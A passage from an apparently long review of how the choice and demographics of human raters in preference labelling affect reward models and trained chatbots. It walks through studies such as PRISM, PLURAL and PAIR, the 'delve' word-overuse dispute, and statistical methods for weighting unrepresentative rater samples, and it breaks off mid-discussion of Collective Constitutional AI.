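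Language and country can also affect how people perceive an item. Pei and Jurgens cite research in which agreement about politeness depended on whether the raters were native speakers. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which Americans were more likely than Indians to see a bird in ambiguous images. That difference could reflect language, which birds people were familiar with, or how they understood the task, rather than country itself.

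There is little evidence that experience with chatbots affects people's ratings, though it plausibly could. In the comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, AI experience and demographics together explained little of the gap in opinion between Prolific and other panels. *HumT DumT* found no significant effect of familiarity on the preference for a less human-like tone. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), a test of a chatbot that screens for depression, found no significant link between chatbot experience and any of four ratings. These results cover only a few kinds of judgment, and frequent users might still differ in how well they spot a mistake that is stated confidently or how much explanation they want.

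### Small groups, many tests and overlapping identities

The largest racial gap in POPQUORN's offensiveness scores, about 0.59 points, is between Hispanic and Black raters. The standard errors suggest that only about five raters were Hispanic, so one unusually lenient person could have created much of the gap. Small groups also explain the most extreme figures in the data from Taubenfeld and colleagues. Raters in the "other" gender category supported the assertive action in 56% of just 25 ratings and the emotionally regulated one in 33% of just 18, well away from the rates for men and women.

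Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' average scores with the original scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They took this as a sign that the original scores mostly reflected White people's views. Group size may account for much of the difference, because averages of several ratings are less noisy than single ratings. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), the dataset has 197 raters in the racial majority and 65 in all the minorities combined, so each comment had about 6.5 ratings from the majority and usually one or none from each minority. Given how much individual raters disagreed, the standard formula for the reliability of averages predicts that a correlation of 0.66 would fall to about 0.42 for single ratings even if every group judged alike.

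Even a very large project can have few votes per comparison once the data is divided by demographic group and model pair. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE votes on 15 models, which form 105 pairs. The largest ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392, or about 136 and 13 per pair if the votes were spread evenly. If 55% of people in both groups prefer model X to model Y, a sample of 13 would show a majority for Y about 36% of the time, and a sample of 136 about 10%. Counting how often the two groups' majorities differ would therefore overstate their disagreement.

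Testing many characteristics creates a similar problem, because some results can be significant by chance. The HopeBot study tested four ratings against nine characteristics. Seven were background characteristics, such as age, gender, ethnicity and education, and the other two were depression test results. The seven background characteristics alone required 28 tests. If none of them mattered, a 5% threshold would still produce 1.4 significant results on average. The study found two. Ratings of how helpful the recommendations were differed by employment status and by previous experience of mental health support. Both differences may be real, but a researcher would need to find them again in new raters before relying on them.

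Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in their multi-country dataset into two equal groups. Only about half of the effects that stood out in one group also stood out in the other, even though the groups had similar demographics and labelled the same texts. Their method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so some of the effects that stood out in only one group may be real but small.

Rater characteristics can also matter in combination even when they don't matter separately. In a dataset of hate speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues found that older people gave lower scores than younger people among strongly conservative raters, but higher scores among strongly liberal raters. An analysis of age alone could average the two patterns and find almost no effect of age. HUMAINE's analysis would also miss such a pattern, because it adjusts separately for age, ethnicity and politics and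 has no term for their combinations.

Studying combinations of demographic traits takes far more raters than studying one trait at a time. Dividing POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness raters by two genders, four racial groups and ten age bands would give 80 groups averaging about three people, and many would be empty. A developer who suspects that older conservatives and older liberals judge answers differently would have to plan that comparison before recruiting, and then invite enough people from both groups.

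## How the choice of raters changes the trained model

Differences between raters matter to users only if the raters give different labels, the reward model learns the difference, training passes it on to the chatbot, and users can notice it in the answers. Most studies test only one or two of these steps.

The difference can grow or shrink on the way. Suppose 60% of one group of raters prefer answer A, while another group is evenly split. A reward model trained on the first group's labels gives A a lead of 0.41, and one trained on the second group's labels gives it no lead. Under ideal training, the chatbot then changes as follows:

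odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(A's lead ÷ penalty strength)

The penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Suppose the chatbot originally wrote A half the time. With a penalty strength of 1, it will write A 60% of the time after training on the first group's labels and 50% of the time after training on the second's. With a strength of 0.1, the figures are 98% and 50%. A 10-point gap between raters can therefore become a 10-point or 48-point gap between chatbots. It can also disappear, for example if religious and secular raters see only secular answers and so have no chance to disagree.

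### Strong and weak designs

In the strongest design, two groups of raters judge the same prompts and answers, and researchers train copies of the same model on each group's labels, so that only the raters vary. The researchers should also train copies on labels from two randomly formed groups, because any two groups will produce somewhat different labels.

If each group of raters also has its own prompts or answers, the trained models may differ because of the topics rather than the raters. Comparing two finished chatbots whose developers probably used different raters gives even weaker evidence, because companies change many things between versions, as OpenAI did in its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The weakest evidence is a resemblance between a finished model's opinions and those of some group, because a model can agree with young graduates even if none of them labelled its training data.

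### Training on labels from different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the strongest design. Its 1,095 raters, recruited through Prolific in the United States and Germany, each scored five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs on gender-related subjects, written by a model without safety filtering so that some would be objectionable.

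The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization. They trained separate copies on labels from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
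| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated the answers 27% higher on emotional awareness | Training on liberals' labels gave 4.9 points more emotional awareness |
| White and Black raters | Black raters rated the answers 44% higher on emotional awareness | Training on White raters' labels gave 4.6 points more emotional awareness |
| Women and men | Men rated the answers 18% less toxic | Training on women's labels gave 3.5 points less toxicity |

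The percentages for raters probably refer to odds, given the statistical model that Ali and colleagues used, so they can't be compared directly with the points for models.

These effects are modest for toxicity and fairly large for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's toxicity labels reduced toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between women's and men's labels. Training on everyone's emotional awareness labels raised emotional awareness by 8 points, so the 4.9-point political gap is more than half the size of that gain.

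Raters who saw more emotional awareness in the answers produced models that GPT-4o-mini scored lower on it. Lenient raters may approve of most answers, so their labels may change a model less. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may rate emotional awareness more like White or liberal raters do. A model trained on Black raters' labels could then score lower with GPT-4o-mini and higher with Black users. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether it agreed equally well with each group. To find out what users notice, Ali and colleagues would need people from both groups to judge both models.

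The women's and men's training sets also contained partly different answers. Everyone drew from the same pool, but each pair had only about three raters. If half of all raters are women, a quarter of the pairs with three raters will have ratings from only one gender.

If Ali and colleagues assigned the answers at random, this adds noise rather than bias. But all seven models learned from the same sets of labels, so a chance difference between the sets could appear in all seven. The models' agreement shows that the effect doesn't depend on one model, but it is weaker evidence that a new sample of women and men would produce the same effect. The main results include no comparison between randomly formed groups.

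In the same study, how the researchers combined labels mattered more than the raters' gender. Training on every individual toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, training on the average rating by 23, and training on the majority verdict by 16. A developer that recruits a balanced group of raters but then takes majority votes may lose more information about their views than the balanced recruiting added.

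An earlier experiment, *Whose Preferences?* (2024), tests whether a model can learn a group's judgments. Raters compared how a content moderator should treat two sentences, and their answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. Models trained on different groups' labels differed significantly in accuracy on the same test set. These models only predicted judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained to satisfy those judgments would behave.

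Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model that mostly learned about particular raters. A chatbot trained on the labels of 20 conservatives may also partly learn what those 20 people like.

### PLURAL and country-specific training

Experiments on national values have so far changed other things along with the raters. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population on sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

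The survey respondents never saw these replies. The labels are an AI model's estimates of what someone with those survey answers would prefer, and the prompts and replies also vary by country. PLURAL therefore tests whether training can pass on national values present in the data, but it can't isolate the effect of replacing, say, American raters with Indian ones.

Agarwal and colleagues trained separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They gave each copy 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of national cultures, and had an AI judge score the replies on nine dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. The average distance between a copy's scores and its country's own scores was 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India) smaller than the original model's. Simply telling the model which country the user came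 from reduced the distance by 1.4% to 6.3%, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

Using real survey answers seems to have helped. In a separate test for India, comparisons generated from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while the same number of comparisons based on survey answers reduced it by 18.1%.

But the trained models still differed much less than the countries did, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. This suggests that part of the improvement came from a shift all five models shared. Suppose two countries score 5 and 6 on a dimension and the original model scores 3. If both trained models move to 4, the error falls by half for one country and by a third for the other, although the models have learned nothing about how the countries differ. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's,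 would show how much of the gain is specific to each country.

The training method caused some of the loss. Fine-tuning directly on the preferred replies, without comparisons, kept about 30% of the variation.

Unusually, PLURAL also tests whether people notice the difference. In one comparison, 104 people from India, Brazil and Japan saw replies from the original model and from the model trained for their country. They chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country's values 66% of the time overall, with 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could have been chance.

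These percentages probably overstate what users would notice in ordinary conversations, because Agarwal and colleagues chose the 36 prompts on which the automated scores differed most. Participants also judged which reply was typical, not which they preferred. An Indian participant might recognise deference to parents as typically Indian but still want different advice.

A second comparison set the PLURAL model against one trained on Community Alignment, whose labels came from people. Participants in India chose the PLURAL model's reply 62% of the time, and those in Brazil 52%. The model trained on AI-made labels did at least as well on this task, perhaps because those labels focused on values, while Community Alignment's raters also judged qualities such as length and clarity.

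### Who gets to choose the model

In their third PRISM case study, Kirk and colleagues examined how a small group's choice of model affects everyone else. They had each simulated group pick its highest-rated model from the 21 existing models in PRISM, without training any new ones, and measured how well that choice suited various populations.

The study compared seven ways of forming the group of raters. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a census-matched sample, and the other three drew 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over. It repeated the draws many times for the US and the UK. For the model each group chose, it calculated the average rating in the population and how often people preferred that model to the others on their screen.

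Smaller random groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that suited people outside that part less well. In the US sample, for example, a group of 100 men gave worse results for the whole population than a representative group of 100.

In the US, 100 White people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of 100 did, but their choices were worse for people who were not White.

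Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of a population is White. White people rate model X at 73 and model Y at 70, while everyone else rates X at 62 and Y at 70. The population's average is 70.8 for X and 70 for Y. An all-White group of raters will usually detect its 3-point preference for X. A representative group prefers X by only 0.8 points, so it will more often choose Y by chance. The all-White group therefore gives the population a slightly higher average rating, but its usual choice, X, is the model that the minority rates 8 points lower.

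Representative raters can help a developer find the most widely liked model, but no model in PRISM was the favourite of a majority. The model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected from chance.

The case study shows that the choice of raters can change which model wins, but it doesn't show how much a reward model would learn from those raters. Picking one of 21 models is also a coarse decision, since a small difference in ratings may either change the winner or have no effect, while training can adjust a model's behaviour gradually.

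### Comparing models' opinions with the public's

Much of the early concern about raters came from comparing finished models with opinion polls. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probability a model assigned to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered most like liberal, well-educated people, whereas earlier models without this training answered more like moderates and people with lower incomes.

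That shift could have come from the raters, many of whom had degrees. But the training also included example answers and written guidelines, so the comparison can't separate the raters' influence from the company's.

The method has a more basic weakness. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The models tended to choose the option labelled "A", regardless of its content. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, most models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options. On average, the untuned models' answers were no closer to those of the US population than an even spread would have been.

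A model that answers almost at random can appear to represent a particular group. Suppose one group splits 55 to 45 on a question and another splits 80 to 20. A model that gives each option 50% is 5 points from the first group and 30 points from the second, so it appears to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained which groups the models seemed to match, both on this survey and on opinion surveys used in earlier work.

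The objection is strongest for smaller and older models. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning on instructions did bring the answers closer to the census. Today's leading chatbots may give more meaningful answers, but their multiple-choice answers may still differ from the advice they give users.

Researchers can avoid the problem of unstable answers by studying the reward model, which scores every option directly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven open reward models, using Pew questions and PRISM. How well the scores matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

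The reward models nevertheless ranked the groups in much the same order. On the Pew questions, they best matched people from the American South and people with less education. This differs from the earlier finding for OpenAI's models, and these groups don't resemble the highly educated rater pools that several developers have described.

Similar scores across the options might explain this result too. If a reward model scores all the options about the same, it will seem to best match the group whose opinions are most evenly divided, and several such models will rank the groups in a similar order. Elle's conversion of scores into opinions doesn't rule this out. Comparing the group rankings with those for a model that gives every option the same score would test this explanation.

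More recent comparisons also disagree about which groups models resemble. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) measures how closely models match individual raters of offensive content, then checks which demographic groups those raters belong to. Within one dataset, different models were closest to different groups. A simple effect of rater demographics could explain this only if the developers had used different raters, and that information is rarely public.

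### The dispute over "delve"

Raters may also influence a model's word choice. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. A 2024 article in *The Guardian* suggested that "delve" came from African raters, because the word is more common in Nigerian business English.

This explanation holds only if the word is more common among the raters, they prefer answers containing it, and their preference made the model use it more. The evidence for each is mixed.

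Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and whose frequency in abstracts had risen without an obvious cause. They found no sign that these words were especially common in any variety of English they checked, but most of their samples had only about a million words, which is small for studying rare words.

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian as in American English. But the Nigerian figure is based on five cases in about 400,000 word pairs, so a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably.

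*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested what raters prefer. The study first compared Llama 3.2 before and after its instruction and preference training. Some words became far more frequent, including "nuanced", which increased more than 80-fold. The study then paired abstracts on the same topic, one with many of these words and one with few. It recruited 400 people in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and excluded nearly half of the possible ratings for reasons such as failed attention checks.

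In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Under the formula for ideal training, a preference that small multiplies the odds of such a text by 1.1 at a penalty strength of 1 and by 2.6 at a strength of 0.1. It could therefore cause noticeable overuse, but probably not an 80-fold increase. "Nuanced" does not fit this explanation well, because when the abstract with more of these words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time.

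The experiment also had no comparison group from Europe or North America. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that people anywhere who skim an unfamiliar abstract might treat such words as a sign of quality. Giving the same pairs to American raters would help separate the effect of the raters' background from the effect of the task.

Chooi looked for signs that Nigerian raters had influenced the writing of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Scale AI closed its labelling platform in Nigeria between the two releases. Chooi compared the models' writing with samples of Nigerian and American English by counting pairs of neighbouring words. Before the final stages of training, both models were about equally close to the two varieties. Afterwards, Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 had moved away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends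 to do.

This is suggestive, but Chooi only infers from Meta's likely use of Scale AI that Nigerians labelled data for Llama 2. Meta also changed much else between the two models, including its use of training data written by other models. The samples of English may differ in subject and formality as well as country, so the result could partly reflect a formal style rather than a Nigerian one.

The counts for "delve" don't support this explanation. After training, the word appeared in 7 of about 224,000 word pairs from Llama 2 and 12 of about 244,000 from Llama 3.1, so it was slightly more common in the model released after the Nigerian platform closed. The counts are too small to be conclusive, and Chooi leaves the question open.

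### Pretraining, guidelines and AI-made labels

A language model learns habits and values from a very large body of text before anyone rates its answers. The formula for ideal training shows why these can persist. Suppose raters give answer A a lead of 0.41, and two models start out writing A 50% and 20% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, they end at 60% and 27%, even though they learned from identical labels. With a strength of 0.1, they end at 98% and 94%, so training nearly erases the original difference.

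The starting model also affects the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score possible answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version "Love".

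Christian and colleagues tested the cause by training their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical labels and settings. An experiment on raters would instead vary the labels and keep the starting model fixed. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed, but it hadn't closed after 77,000 comparisons. With a second dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others at that point.

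By this threshold, PRISM's 27,000 comparisons and HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,000 may be too few to override a starting model's values. But the threshold comes from one-word answers to abstract questions. Ordinary preference data contains few comparisons between love and freedom, so even a large dataset may contain little information about that choice. Labels that directly addressed a disputed value might change a reward model much faster.

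Reward models can also pick up preferences that neither the raters nor the starting model explains well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests surface features such as length by comparing answers that differ in one feature. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. If a chatbot writes long answers, its developer should therefore check whether the raters preferred long answers before concluding that it chose the wrong raters.

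The effect of written guidelines is harder to separate from the effect of the raters, because the labels reflect both. Researchers could measure the guidelines' effect by having each group of raters label half of the items with the guidelines and half without them.

Guidelines can also shape a model without any raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes experiments in which reward models were built from written criteria and used to fine-tune three open models, whose answers were then scored for political lean from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). Changing the criteria in such a system could shift the chatbot's politics without any change in the rater pool.

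AI-made labels can hide the effect of changing raters. A company could replace its rater pool and see little change in its chatbot if most labels came from an AI judge trained on the old pool's preferences. To measure the effect of the new raters, the company would also have to retrain the judge on their preferences.

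## Correcting an unrepresentative sample

A developer can correct a skewed sample by recruiting different raters before collecting labels, or by giving some raters' labels more weight afterwards. Only recruitment adds judgments that the data would otherwise lack. If a pool has few older raters, for example, weighting assumes that those few judge as other older people would.

### Recruiting a better sample

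For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers the target population, and they know each person's chance of selection. They don't need to know which traits affect people's judgments, because a random draw resembles the population, apart from chance differences, in impatience and a taste for long answers as well as in age and education. The people who accept the invitation may not resemble it, however. A company has a usable list of its own account holders, but not of everyone its chatbot affects.

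A cheaper method is to use quotas, where the recruiter sets a number of places for each group and takes volunteers until the places are full. This guarantees enough raters over 65, for example, but they may not be typical of their age group, because people over 65 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with technology than most.

A developer with users around the world also has to divide the raters between countries. If 5% of users live in one country and the developer can afford 1,000 raters, a proportional sample would include 50 people from that country, and the standard error for the percentage of them who prefer a given response could reach 7 percentage points. Recruiting 200 would halve the error, and weighting could then reduce their share of the overall result to 5%.

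Anthropic (2026) used this approach within the United States for its Public Record, a survey of 51,993 people's opinions about AI. The polling company YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, including small ones, and set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state. Weighting then matched each state's share of the sample to its share of the population.

A sample with country quotas still excludes people who can't read English if the prompts and answers are in English. A developer can translate the answers, but raters then judge the translator's wording as well as the model's. If the chatbot writes in each language instead, raters in different countries see different answers, which makes their preferences harder to compare.

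### Three ways to use population figures

Post-stratification divides the population and the raters into the same cells, such as combinations of age, sex and education. Each rater's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. If women under 35 with a degree make up 5% of the population and 10% of the raters, each of them gets a weight of 0.5. Sarig and colleagues point out that this requires population figures for every combination, and that a cell with very few raters can produce very large weights.

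Raking needs only the total for each characteristic. Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 40 people under 50 with a degree, 20 under 50 without one, 20 older people with a degree and 20 without. In the population, half of people are under 50 and 40% have a degree. The developer adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats until both match:

| Step | Under 50 | With a degree |
|---|---|---|
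| Before weighting | 60% | 60% |
| Adjust for age | 50% | 58.3% |
| Adjust for education | 46.9% | 40% |
| Adjust for age again | 50% | 40.5% |
| Adjust for education again | 49.9% | 40% |

Raking can match a sample to the population's totals for age and education and still give the wrong share of, say, older people with degrees. Sarig and colleagues therefore recommend other methods for drawing conclusions about a subgroup, such as young adults, when the data allows.

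Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which Eckman and colleagues also list in their short course, estimates opinions instead of weighting people. A statistical model first estimates how people in each cell would judge, using data from similar cells to make the estimates for small cells more stable. If all four raters in a cell choose answer A, but similar raters choose it 60% of the time, the model might estimate 70%. The researcher then averages the estimates according to each cell's share of the population. This avoids very large weights, but each question needs its own model, and a developer needs preferences for many thousands of pairs of answers.

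### PAIR

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting raters improves a trained model. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, starts with the post-stratification formula:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the pool

Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but two thirds of the raters are type A and one third are type B. Type A raters get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75, and type B raters get 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio matters, so the developer can multiply both weights by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. The developer can then include each type A label once in the training data and each type B label twice, without changing the training software.

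The researchers tried this in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets from their experiment on task design. They took 12 real labels for each tweet and calculated the share that called it offensive. They then invented two types of rater. Type A was less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same amount, which ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They drew simulated labels for four training sets:

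| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Skewed, corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained a small language model on each set and measured its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of people who found each tweet offensive. The models trained on skewed sets were worse calibrated, especially when the two types differed more. Correcting the skewed sets with PAIR made calibration about as good as with the representative set.

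F1, a score for the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts, hardly differed between the training sets, which makes sense because a moderate shift in probability changes few verdicts. With the largest gap between the types, a tweet that 70% of the population would call offensive gets that label from 60% of the skewed pool, so the verdict is still "offensive". The same shift would matter more for a reward model. If 70% of people prefer an answer, its reward should be 0.85 higher than the other answer's, but labels showing 60% support would make it only 0.41 higher.

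For hate speech, the results were unclear. PAIR didn't improve calibration, and over part of the range, models trained on the skewed sets were even better calibrated than those trained on the representative set. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data and to the design of the simulation.

Part of the design could produce this result by itself. Suppose type A raters are 20 points less likely than the original raters to call a tweet hate speech, and type B raters are 20 points more likely. If none of the original raters called a tweet hate speech, type A's rate stays at 0%, because it can't go lower, while type B's rises to 20%. The average is then 10% in the representative set and 6.7% in the skewed set. The paper's calibration measure compares predictions with the original 0%, so the skewed set scores better even though it represents the simulated population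 less well. This problem doesn't arise for tweets that divided the original raters fairly evenly, and when the researchers repeated the analysis on those tweets, PAIR did seem to help with hate speech.

The simulation used text classifiers and invented rater types, with no preference data. It also tested weighting under ideal conditions, because the weights used exactly the trait that made raters differ. Real developers would have to guess which traits make raters differ.

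### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a result depend more on a few raters, which increases chance error. A common estimate of the loss, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is

effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

In the PAIR example, six labels have a weight of 0.75 and three have a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 9 and their squares to 10.125, so the effective number of labels is 81 ÷ 10.125 = 8. The corrected set has 12 rows per tweet, because three labels appear twice, but it is only as informative as eight labels with equal weights. A developer who calculates the uncertainty from the 12 rows will underestimate it.

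Losing one label in nine is a small loss, but weighting can lose far more when a group is rare among the raters. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 20 of 1,000 raters, and each rater gives one label. Those 20 raters each get a weight of 10 and the others get about 0.8, which reduces the effective number of labels from 1,000 to 377.

Weighting improves the result only if the group judges differently enough from everyone else. If its support for an answer differs by 20 points, the unweighted result has a bias of 3.6 points and a typical error of about 3.9. Weighting removes the bias and leaves a chance error of 2.6 points. If the gap is only 5 points, the typical error is 1.8 points without weights and 2.6 with them, so weighting makes the result worse. The typical error is the same with or without weights at a gap of about 11 points. With more raters, chance error shrinks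 and weighting helps at smaller gaps. Developers can also cap the largest weights, which leaves a little bias but reduces chance error.

The Public Record shows how weighting can reduce precision in a large survey. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 people would have. The survey had almost twice as many respondents, so weighting seems to have cut the effective sample size by about half. In return, the survey produced usable figures for most small states. The margin covers only chance error, not any bias from who joins YouGov's panel.

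### A test on preference data

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried quotas and weights on PRISM. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use sortition to select members by lottery while meeting quotas. The researchers set quotas for seven characteristics of US adults, including religion, education and employment, and drew a panel of 145 from PRISM's 1,394 available raters. They trained one model on the panel's labels alone. They trained another on everyone's labels, weighting each rater by the chance of being drawn for such a panel.

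They compared these models with one trained on all the labels without weights, and another trained on PRISM's own representative US sample. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on 75 rules that about 1,000 Americans had helped to create, and then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the rules. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the ranking was:

| Rank | Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison |
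|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |
| 2 | PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| 3 | Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| 4 | Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |

The unweighted model lost to the panel model 62% of the time and to the weighted model 52% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce models that better reflect the public's values.

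The paper proves that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representation were the main cause of the panel-trained models' gains, the weighted model should have gained roughly as much as a model trained on a typical panel, but it gained far less. Even its small gain may not come from demographics, because the weighting also gave each rater an equal say regardless of how many labels they supplied, and the unweighted model's training did not.

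The models also ranked higher the fewer comparisons they had learned from. All of them trained for the same number of steps, so the panel model saw each comparison about ten times as often as the unweighted model did. Sana and colleagues retrained the two models with smaller datasets for fewer steps, so that training changed them about as much as the others, and the order stayed the same. This makes dataset size a less likely explanation for the ranking but doesn't rule it out. The main comparison lacks a useful control, a model trained on 145 raters drawn at random without quotas.

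The panel also shows how loosely quotas can define a population. It was meant to represent Americans, but only 56 of its 145 raters came from PRISM's US studies, and 27 came from its UK studies. A British Christian with a degree could count toward the quotas, although the US and UK differ in many ways that the seven quotas don't cover.

### What weights can't repair

Weights correct only for the traits that a developer has recorded. Suppose heavy chatbot users make up 60% of raters in every age group but 20% of the population. They prefer answer A 70% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. Support for A is then 60% among raters but 50% in the population. Weighting by age leaves the result at 60%, because heavy users are equally overrepresented at every age. This is a practical concern because Pauketat and colleagues found a largely unexplained gap between Prolific and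 other panels.

Weighting can't represent a group that has no raters in the pool. Sarig and colleagues give the example of studying North America by surveying only people in the United States. Even detailed information about those respondents is unlikely to make them represent Canadians. The gap is less obvious in The Public Record, which surveyed internet users but weighted them to match all US residents aged 16 and over. Online 80-year-olds therefore stand in for 80-year-olds who never go online, and the survey can't show whether the two groups agree.

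False profiles do more damage once a developer applies weights. In the example with 1,000 raters, suppose 8 of the 20 people who claim to belong to the rare group don't. Those 8 are 0.8% of the raters but receive 8% of the total weight. Eckman and colleagues (2024) note that some crowdworkers give false demographic answers to protect their privacy, so even people who rate honestly and carefully can end up with the wrong weights.

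PAIR also had several labels for every tweet. Many preference datasets have only one label per prompt, so a developer can't reweight the raters on any single item. The developer can still weight labels across the whole dataset, and the reward model may learn the right balance from similar prompts. But when raters write their own prompts, weighting the raters also changes the mix of topics. For example, if older raters ask more about health, counting their labels twice also gives health questions more weight.

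Even with perfect weights, a reward model averages people's preferences, and training a chatbot on it can nearly eliminate the answers a minority prefers. Suppose 80% of a population prefers a secular answer to a question about grief and 20% prefers a religious one. A reward model trained on correctly weighted labels scores the secular answer 1.39 higher. If the chatbot originally wrote each kind half the time, ideal training with a penalty of strength 1 for departing from its original behavior would make it write the secular answer 80% of the time. With a strength of 0.1, it would write the religious answer about once in a million replies.

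### Separate scores for groups

A group-aware reward model gives an answer a separate score for each group of raters. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores instead of one. Suppose everyone rates one answer 60 out of 100, while two thirds of people rate a second answer 90 and the rest rate it 0. Both answers average 60, so an ordinary reward model that learns averages would score them the same. A distributional model can reveal the difference, and so can a group-aware model if its groups match the split in opinion.

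The developer can then choose the answer with the best average, avoid answers that any group strongly dislikes, or give different users different answers. Weighting each group's score by its share of the population would correct the average for every prompt, much as multilevel regression with post-stratification corrects the estimate for one survey question.

These models still depend on the sample. A group's scores come from its members in the pool, so they are unreliable if the pool has only a few and have no basis if it has none. Someone also has to decide which groups get their own scores.

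### Asking the public for rules

Companies have also recruited members of the public to help set the rules for a model's behaviour. A rule can influence millions of answers, so a company can involve a more carefully chosen group than it could afford for routine labelling. But someone then has to turn the group's opinions into rules, and an AI model usually applies the rules to particular answers.

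Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an exercise the company ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website where people vote on statements and add their own, to suggest rules for a chatbot. Recruiters matched the sample to the population on age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't match it on race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

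Participants also had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this test, people submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The project's research paper, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), argues that the test probably didn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But about four in ten had not, and people who knew nothing about chatbots may have wanted different rules.

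Participants proposed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable ones. To choose between them, the researchers grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two opinion groups, and multiplied the groups' levels of support:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

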